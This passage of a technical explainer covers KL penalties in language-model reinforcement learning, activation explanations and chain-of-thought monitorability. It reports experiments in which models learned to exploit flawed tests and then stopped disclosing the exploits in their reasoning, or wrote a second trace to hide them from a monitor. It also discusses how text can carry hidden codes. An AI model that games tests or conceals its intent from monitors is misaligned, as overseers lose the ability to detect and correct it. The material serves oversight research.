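The penalty does not keep text accurate, either. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per model on each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles. The untuned model's summaries looked natural, but only 6 of 30 were accurate on each dataset. After reinforcement learning with a penalty towards the untuned model, 26 were accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news. The improvement must have come from the reward, since labellers had been told to mark down inaccuracy and the untuned model was mostly inaccurate. The trained models became more accurate largely by copying whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

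### Other ways to keep text fluent

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, tested an additional safeguard called natural language policy optimisation (NLPO). NLPO keeps a copy of the policy and updates it periodically. At each position in the text, it uses the copy to find the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. During training, the policy can sample only from that set, so it cannot choose unlikely tokens, which a KL penalty would only discourage.

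One study trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. It measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable to a language model.

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
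| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |
| PPO with KL penalty, no discounting | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| NLPO with KL penalty, no discounting | 0.624 | 43.7 |

Restricting the tokens did little by itself. Without the penalty, perplexity rose almost as much under NLPO as under PPO, probably because NLPO uses a recent copy of the policy to choose which tokens to permit. If the policy drifts towards nonsense, NLPO will start to permit tokens that continue the nonsense.

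The last two rows show that a KL penalty does not guarantee low perplexity. The standard runs discounted the final reward a token received by 5% for each token after it, so the first token of a 50-token text received only 8% of the reward. When the reward was not discounted, early tokens received all of it, and perplexity rose as much as it had without the penalty.

Perplexity is a limited measure of readability. Supervised training raised perplexity above the level of penalised PPO, even though it only imitates existing text. The scoring model was GPT-2, the same kind of model as the reference, so the penalty pushed down nearly the same quantity that the test measured.

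A developer could reward low perplexity directly by adding β · ln π_ref(y | x) to the reward, as Jaques and colleagues did in their first version. This is the KL penalty without its entropy term. In theory, the best policy then gives the same response to a prompt every time, whereas under the full penalty it gives equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the reference model. In practice the difference may be small. Jaques and colleagues restored some variety by sampling each note according to its learned value, and listeners rated those melodies about as highly as those from the full KL penalty.

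Another option is to keep training on ordinary human text during reinforcement learning. The loss on that text equals a constant plus KL(data, π), so it works like the forward penalty described earlier and has the same weakness against rare, high-scoring exploits. It also measures the policy on documents rather than on the task's prompts, and a network might write well on the documents but badly on the prompts.

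A rule is simpler when a defect is easy to define. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations to end at a sentence boundary, so they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any sample without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

### Explanations of a network's activations

In 2026, several groups used the penalty with a reward that involves no judgement of the text. They wanted to describe a language model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. A verbaliser receives an activation and writes an explanation of it, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. The verbaliser's reward depends on how close the reconstruction comes, so nonsense that the reconstructor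 could decode would score as well as clear English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the KL penalty and a warm start with keeping the explanations readable. In the warm start, the verbaliser first learns to reproduce summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The penalty could not have replaced the warm start if its reference was the untrained verbaliser, because that model writes nonsense when given an activation. Since the two measures were used together, the results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

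The protection was also incomplete. Writing quality fell steadily during training, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found the same when they repeated the method on three open models. They used a language model as the judge in three separate roles:

- The usefulness judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the original text or about what the model would do next.
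- The support judge saw the explanation and the original text, and looked for claims that the text contradicted or did not support.
- The writing judge saw only the explanation and counted unclear wording, internal contradictions and needless repetition.

Even with a KL penalty towards the warm-started model, the number of writing defects per explanation rose by 0.71 to 1.00 during training, although the explanations became more useful. About 80% of the claims made by the finished models were not supported by the original text.

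Lek and colleagues then changed the reward but kept a KL penalty. They added noise to the activation and scored how much the explanation helped a network remove it, over a range of noise levels, instead of scoring one reconstruction. Usefulness improved about as much as before, but writing defects rose by only 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation, and the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its starting level. They cannot attribute the whole improvement to the reward, because they also ran the models differently. Informal experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggested that removing a logarithm from their reward improved the writing at a given quality of reconstruction. A developer whose penalised policy writes badly should therefore look at the reward as well as β.

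The choice of reference model also affects what the penalty can preserve. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained a similar pair of models but measured divergence from the original model, which was given the generated description without the activation or any instructions. This reference can favour fluent English but not a description that fits the activation, so the topic has to come from the reconstruction reward.

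From a description alone, Chalnev's system picked out the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But when the source text had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. A reader without the source text couldn't notice these errors.

### Hidden meaning in fluent text

A policy that writes for another model may put information into its text that people cannot see. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar (2025) trained agents to hold discussions in a game where players try to find an impostor, and rewarded messages by how much they influenced the other agents. Under such a reward, a message in a private code would score as well as a clear argument with the same influence.

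The KL penalty limits how much information a text can carry, but not whether the text states it plainly or in code. Suppose a sender has access to a fact that the reference lacks. The average information about that fact in the sender's text, measured in nats, cannot exceed the sender's average divergence from the reference. If the reference opens letters with "Dear" and "Hello" equally often, a sender can answer a yes-or-no question by choosing between them. This adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of divergence, and every letter still reads naturally. A limit of 10 nats, the target in the sentiment task, is enough to identify one of about 22,000 equally likely messages. A plain sentence carrying the same information would need at least as much divergence, so lowering the limit restricts plain statements as well as codes.

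Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the explanations in ways that preserved their meaning. They paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then checked how well the reconstructor could still recover the activation. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order.

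The verbaliser could also encode information in its choice of false statements, which paraphrasing would preserve. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started a verbaliser on deliberately false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, but the reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% after an ordinary warm start.

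Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, which might be enough for the reconstructor. Alternatively, the errors might follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode. In a side experiment, a verbaliser trained to write only the paragraph about the last token reached 67%, which favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

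*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examines individual claims instead of whole explanations. The method reverses one claim at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. In one case Dingeto describes, reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim, so a high reconstruction score does not guarantee that an explanation is true.

### Blandness and inherited faults

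The penalty discourages unusual text whether or not it is good, so a stock phrase stays more common than a fresher one that is equally cheerful. Seven of the nine printed samples from Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy contain a smile, which fits this pattern. Smiling is common in fiction and easily makes a scene happier, so it raises the reward while adding little divergence. Nine samples from three excerpts are too few to measure the effect, and the reward for cheerfulness clearly contributed to the smiles as well.

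The policy can also keep the reference model's faults. The melodies from Jaques and colleagues' third version still contained some repeated notes, which the researchers attributed to the original network's strong preference for repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations kept the short paragraphs and bold headings of the Claude summaries throughout training. In the most serious case, from Ramamurthy and colleagues, the pretrained model did badly at two of the tasks, writing a sentence from a list of words and describing part of a table. The penalty pulled the policy towards nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference reduced the problem.

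Some habits disappear quickly because they reduce the reward. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The trained verbaliser reproduced it reliably at first, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. They used Anthropic's released code, and according to Lek and colleagues, that recipe includes a KL penalty towards the warm-started model. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so dropping the useless sentence left more room for information that helped reconstruction. A desirable habit, such as adding a caution, could disappear in the same way if it does not increase the reward.

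### A procedure for setting the penalty by readability

These results suggest the following order of work when the reward does not measure readability.

1. Sample from the proposed reference on the task's own prompts and read the results. If it writes badly, fine-tune it on good examples first, since no value of β will help. If it writes well only at a low sampling temperature, build the temperature into the reference. Ziegler and colleagues did this by dividing the model's raw token scores by 0.7 before training. A token that had been 100 times less likely than another became about 720 times less likely, which made odd word choices more expensive.

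2. Write down what counts as a defect, with separate questions for grammar, consistency, relevance and repetition. Lek and colleagues required their writing judge to quote the exact words at fault, which makes its verdicts easy to check. Count the defects in the reference's own samples to get a baseline.

3. Train short runs at several strengths. For short continuations, 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token is a reasonable place to start, since Ziegler and colleagues' samples at those levels were readable. The unreadable Reddit summaries described earlier were at 5.2.

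4. Mix the outputs with samples from the reference and give them to readers who do not know which is which. Choose the weakest penalty that keeps defects within an agreed margin of the baseline. Small samples will not settle this. If 5% of the reference's texts and 10% of the policy's have a defect, 200 texts from each give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points on a difference of 5.

5. Use people, or a model unrelated to the reference, for the final measurement. Ramamurthy and colleagues asked people to rate quality and fluency separately. Automatic measures put models with supervised training followed by PPO ahead of models with supervised training alone on all five tasks that people rated, but people reversed the order on two of them.

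6. Check content separately, with the source at hand. A reader who sees only the text can judge whether it is clear, but not whether it is true. If another model will act on the text, paraphrase it and see whether that model does equally well, then reverse individual claims and see whether it does worse.

7. Keep reading samples while the full run is under way, look for phrases that recur across unrelated prompts, and let the readers stop the run.

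## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, but the reward usually depends only on the answer. Such a reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, just as the reward for cheerful stories did nothing to keep them grammatical. Developers want readable reasoning partly because it can reveal misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious or harmful interactions, which developers can block, replace with safer actions or review.

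Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties that a monitor needs reasoning to have. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning. *Coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will sort a list and check the edge cases, then submits a program with the tests' expected outputs typed in. Its reasoning is legible but lacks coverage, because it omits the decision to type in the outputs. A KL penalty can help with legibility, but in one set of experiments it made models omit this kind of step.

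### Why reasoning drifts

Let z be the chain of thought and a the answer. Without a penalty, training maximises E[r(a)], so z affects the reward only through a. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this training as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. Such training favours steps that help the model reach that answer, whether or not anyone else can understand them.

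Chance can then change how the model writes. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time whether it reasons in full sentences or in muddled fragments. The two styles earn the same reward on average, but each update uses only a few samples. If seven of eight muddled responses succeed and only six of eight clear ones do, the update makes muddled writing more likely. The next batch may have the opposite effect, but nothing steadily returns the style to where it started, so small shifts can accumulate.

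A KL penalty supplies that pull. The divergence splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer:

KL(π, π_ref) = KL( π(z), π_ref(z) ) + E[ KL( π(a | z), π_ref(a | z) ) ]

The first part of the penalty discourages reasoning that the reference policy would rarely write, even when that reasoning doesn't affect the reward. But a weak penalty may not be enough. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with one, and its reasoning still mixed languages and was often hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned the model on readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced accuracy.

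### Measuring unreadable reasoning

Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Within a family of similarly trained models, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning, and legibility fell as questions became harder.

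Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the reasoning and gave higher scores to less legible text. For R1, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, removed the multiple-choice options and sampled three responses to each. The average illegibility score was 4.30 for R1, 4.59 for R1-Zero and 3.78 for QwQ. Jose reported that 29.4% of R1's chains scored above 7.

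The R1 result probably came from a faulty server. Jose used a copy of R1 hosted by Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code with a copy hosted by another company, Novita, and none of the responses scored above 5.

| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
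| Novita | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

Novita's copy was also more accurate, which suggests that the gibberish was a defect and not a better way of thinking. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose thought the QwQ results depended less on the host, but was not confident. The grader also introduced error by sometimes giving high illegibility scores to text that was merely hard to follow.

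To test whether the strange text was useful, Jose also cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and made the model continue from what was left. This lowered accuracy by 53%. But the cut removed any ordinary steps among the nonsense after that point. If a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem and its text turns strange after 1,000, cutting it there removes two thirds of its working. Cutting a readable solution at the same place might do as much damage. Something after the cut was therefore useful, but it could have been the strange words, the readable steps around them or the chance to keep working.

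In a separate test, Jose sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. More legible reasoning went with higher accuracy on some questions and lower accuracy on others. If the strange text were necessary for correct answers, more legible responses should have been wrong more often.

Besides a grader's impression of the prose, legibility can be measured by how well a weaker model can use the reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete chains of thought and measured how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 chains from 12 reasoning models, the highest-performing and the most efficient models scored lowest on this measure. Their reasoning might read well sentence by sentence and still skip steps that a weaker reader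 needs, so a developer who relies on a small model as a monitor should test that model directly.

### Compression, drift and leftover habits

One explanation for strange reasoning is that the model is compressing its text. Long chains of thought use a lot of compute, so developers often subtract a length penalty from the reward, and a model can reduce the penalty by dropping words. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty, starts long logic puzzles in nearly complete sentences and later drops verbs and the spaces after commas. Some of OpenAI's models leave out words such as "the" and "is".

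But some of these abbreviations save nothing. In a puzzle about animals, DeepSeek-V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A later passage of 92 tokens would have taken 89 with the names written in full. The model was probably imitating the way people write notes to themselves. Its mistakes can look human too. One chain of thought contained a Chinese phrase in which one character was replaced by another that sounds the same. People easily make this mistake when typing phonetically, but a model has no such reason to make it.

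Compression should also pack more information into each token, which would raise the entropy of the token frequencies. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B, this entropy was about 0.7 bits lower in the reasoning version's chains of thought than in the ordinary version's. This is weak evidence against compression, because text meant for users contains varied wording that adds entropy but little useful information. Training could remove that variety first and start compressing later.

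*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes training a small model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for reasoning that a Claude model rated as illegible. The small model exploited a weak version of the rater by writing nonsense before an ordinary solution. With a stronger version, it never produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 steps and a billion tokens. Such reasoning is therefore hard for a small model to discover by trial and error, but a much larger model might be able to.

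Unrewarded drift explains some of the stranger cases better than a length penalty does. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and in some tests it used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in web text. A length penalty would not encourage this repetition, because repeating a word adds tokens. Transcripts from before o3's safety training lack the extreme repetition but already use familiar words in new senses. Drift during the main training can explain the new senses, while the repetition seems to have come from the safety training.

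The third explanation is leftover habits. A useless phrase that happens to appear in several correct solutions is rewarded along with them and becomes more common. A model may also keep writing a check that once helped it but no longer affects the answer. Later models may inherit such habits if developers train them on an earlier model's reasoning.

These causes can operate together, and public evidence rarely shows which is responsible because laboratories disclose little about their training. For example, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised the reasoning of its models before Claude 4.5, and later models learned from earlier ones' reasoning, so the readable reasoning of Claude models does not show that rewarding answers alone keeps text readable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes further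 cases in which Anthropic supervised reasoning unintentionally.

A KL penalty should counter drift and useless habits, since both make text less probable under the reference model. It is less effective against compression that follows human shorthand, because a reference model trained on many people's notes may assign such text a fairly high probability.

### Models that stopped mentioning their exploits

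In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an unwelcome effect of the penalty. Its researchers trained language models on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. The prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them, but the reward depended only on whether the tests passed. They chose problems that the model could solve less than 2% of the time, so cheating was by far the easiest way to earn the reward.

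The training followed DAPO, except that some runs added a KL penalty to the loss with β = 0.02. A language model then compared each chain of thought with the submitted program. It counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the two did not match, for example if the trained model reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted an exploit.

The models learned to cheat with or without the penalty. Reasoning from Olmo-3-32B, an open model, was consistently less faithful with the penalty across three random seeds. For Qwen2.5-32B, which the Institute trained with only one seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions had given it a strong tendency to write honest-looking reasoning.

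The penalised models' reasoning could therefore look like a sincere attempt at the problem while the program still exploited the tests. A developer who read only the reasoning would have found the penalised run more reassuring.

### The penalty as a hidden reward

According to the Institute, the penalty acts as a hidden reward on every token of the reasoning, and this reward is lower for tokens that are less likely under the reference model than under the policy. It can discourage the model from mentioning exploits even if nobody writes a rule against doing so. The reference model's reasoning is usually about solving the problem, so a sentence about fooling the tests contains tokens that are unlikely under that model. If the policy can cheat without writing the sentence, including it adds no reward for passing the tests but still adds to the penalty, so training removes the sentence and keeps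 the exploit.

The outcome should differ when the model has to work out the exploit in writing. Dropping the reasoning would then lower the reward for passing the tests, and at a small β that loss would outweigh the penalty. To see how often exploits need written reasoning, the Institute gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini several sets of tasks with known flaws. The models could almost always find the exploits without reasoning in text. They would not normally use these exploits, so the test measured ability rather than typical behaviour.

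At β = 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss. A small penalty can still determine what the reasoning contains if the main reward does not depend on that content.

The form of the penalty may also matter. Suppose the reference mentions an exploit in 1% of its chains of thought and then uses it half the time. In the other 99% it reasons honestly and uses the exploit once in a thousand. A policy that always exploits the tests can do so openly or silently:

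| Policy | Divergence in reasoning | Divergence in answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always mentions the exploit and uses it | 4.6 nats | 0.7 nats | 5.3 nats |
| Never mentions the exploit but uses it | 0.01 nats | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats |

Open cheating has the smaller total because the reference is likely to write the exploit once it has described it. Both policies earn the same reward, so the best penalised policy would keep the reference's ratio of open to silent exploits, about five to one, at any β. In this example, a penalty on the whole response doesn't favour hiding the exploit.

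But a penalty in the loss treats each token separately. It counts the reasoning's own 4.6 nats but ignores that the reasoning reduces the answer's divergence from 6.9 nats to 0.7. This pushes the model towards honest-looking reasoning, even though silent cheating has the larger total divergence. The Institute's penalty was in the loss, so this could explain part of its result. If so, putting the k1 estimate in the reward should lead the model to hide fewer exploits, because earlier tokens would then get credit for reducing later divergence. The Institute did not test that version, and the effect would also depend on how often the reference model cheats silently.

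The Institute considered two other explanations. The same three exploits worked on every problem, so the models might have memorised them and no longer needed to reason. But Olmo kept mentioning the same exploits when trained without the penalty, so memorisation alone cannot explain the difference. The models might also have worked out the exploits without writing down their reasoning. The researchers think it more likely that the penalty suppressed mentions of the exploits, partly because the reasoning became more faithful when they stopped applying the penalty to it.

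### Penalising only the output

The simplest remedy is to leave out the penalty, but then nothing in the training limits drift. The Institute therefore applied the penalty to the submitted program but not to the reasoning, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning.

The remaining half shows that the direct penalty on reasoning tokens was not the only cause. Once a model has learned to cheat without reasoning about it, the reward does not encourage mentioning the exploit, with or without a penalty. An output-only penalty also does not protect against unreadable reasoning, so a developer would need another way to keep the reasoning readable.

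### Rewarding faithful reasoning

The Institute also kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the language-model judge found the reasoning unfaithful. A successful exploit therefore earned 4 points if the reasoning disclosed it and 3.5 if it did not. Nearly all the reasoning became faithful, but the rewards still favored cheating because an honest failure earned less than either kind of exploit.

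This result may look better than it is, because the same judge supplied the reward and measured faithfulness. A model could learn to earn the reward with a stock sentence about the exploit, or with wording that the judge scores as faithful but another reader would not. The Institute said the reward might be gamed and was unsure what other effects it might have. A developer who uses such a reward should measure faithfulness with a separate judge and check some responses by hand.

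In the Institute's work with OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, the models learned to write two reasoning traces, one after the other, and described the exploit in only one. A judge that read only the other trace would have missed the exploit.

On the Institute's tests for broader misalignment, models that cheated openly in their reasoning also showed roughly three times as much misaligned behaviour as those that cheated silently. This held both for models trained without the penalty and for those trained with it and rewarded for faithfulness. The researchers suggest that a model that repeatedly reasons about cheating may absorb the behaviour more deeply, while one that has only memorised an exploit may learn little that carries over to other situations.

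If that is right, a remedy that makes cheating easier to see can also make the model worse. That would still be a poor reason to prefer hidden cheating, because the monitor would miss the behaviour that developers most need to correct. If the cheating is visible, developers can at least find the flaw in the tests, fix it and train again from an earlier checkpoint.

### Whether it happens in production

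The Institute called its investigation preliminary and was unsure how much the effect matters for commercial models. The effect requires an exploit that survives the developer's checks, a model that can use it without written reasoning, and some pressure on the reasoning. The three exploits were realistic, since Anthropic's production training had contained the same ones, but they were unusually easy to learn, partly because they worked on every problem. Commercial models may also start with more faithful reasoning than Olmo or Qwen.

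It is also unclear how many commercial models are trained with such a penalty on their reasoning, because most closed laboratories don't say. Some methods have a similar effect under other names. For example, the distillation stages of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 pull the new model's probabilities for every token towards a teacher's. If the teacher's reasoning leaves out an exploit, this training pushes the new model to leave it out too. The Institute therefore recommends that companies which say they do not train on the chain of thought also disclose indirect pressures such as this.

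### Google's accidental penalty

Direct pressure on reasoning can have the same result. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning.

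Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) brought the case to wider attention in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

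If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Open hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the model's writing far more than its behavior. Hacking-related words fell by 61%, much more than open hacks did, so the model probably discussed even its open hacks more briefly.

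In a similar run at Google where the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused the drop.

Google's penalty depended on how the reasoning described shortcuts, while the Institute's KL penalty depended only on how unlikely the text was under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues' sign-flip bug had already shown that a KL penalty can keep text fluent while its content goes badly wrong. In both the Google and the Institute cases, though, training penalized honest descriptions of the exploit while still rewarding the exploit. In a framework from Google DeepMind, such rewards are "in conflict", because reasoning that scores well cannot also describe the computation that makes the output score well.

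*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the reward accidentally depended on the reasoning in training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' intentions, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make those intentions less readable. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

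The amount of pressure could explain why Google saw an effect and OpenAI did not. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI does not publish how much reinforcement learning its models receive. Even a small fraction of a very large run might involve more training than the experiments researchers use to estimate the danger.

### Choosing between readable and faithful reasoning

A trainer who has to risk either readability or faithfulness should usually protect faithfulness. A monitor can flag unreadable reasoning, and a developer can then stop the run or block the response. If the reasoning looks honest but omits an exploit, the monitor has nothing to flag. This advice assumes that someone will act on the warnings. If most of the reasoning is unreadable, flagging all of it is no more useful than having no monitor.

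The conflict is smaller when the tests are sound, because there are then no exploits for the penalty to hide. A weak penalty on the whole response is a reasonable way to limit drift in mathematics with reliable answer checks. In programming, a model may be able to pass the tests without solving the problem, so it is safer to start from a model that already reasons clearly and penalise only the output.

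If legibility then declines, one alternative to restoring the full penalty is a narrow reward for the form of the reasoning, such as DeepSeek's reward for using a single language. This reward does not conflict with faithfulness the way a penalty for mentioning exploits does, because a model can describe an exploit in plain English as easily as an honest solution. A broader reward for "good reasoning" is riskier, because a judge may prefer reasoning that sounds honest.

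The choice of reference matters if the penalty stays on the reasoning. If the reference is likely to write that it is taking a shortcut, the policy incurs a smaller penalty for writing the same. Before the run, the trainer can test the reference on tasks with planted flaws and count how often it exploits them with and without disclosing it in the reasoning. Fine-tuning the reference on examples of reasoning that openly discloses shortcuts might help, although the Institute did not try it.

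During training, it helps to log the divergence of the reasoning separately from that of the output. In the Institute's runs, the reasoning diverged much less when it was unfaithful. If the reward rises and the output drifts far while the reasoning hardly changes, there is therefore reason to inspect the programs themselves. This pattern does not prove that the model is cheating, since a model can also learn a better way to write code without changing how it reasons.

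Legibility and coverage also need separate measurements. The judge of legibility should see only the reasoning, while the judge of coverage should compare it with the output and look for steps that the reasoning does not explain. Planting flaws in the tests gives a more direct check, because the trainer knows which programs exploit them and can count how many of these cases the reasoning mentions. A short run without the penalty gives a baseline. If cheating is equally common in both runs but the reasoning mentions it less in the penalised run, the penalty is hiding the cheating, and the trainer should stop applying it to the reasoning and fix the tests before continuing.
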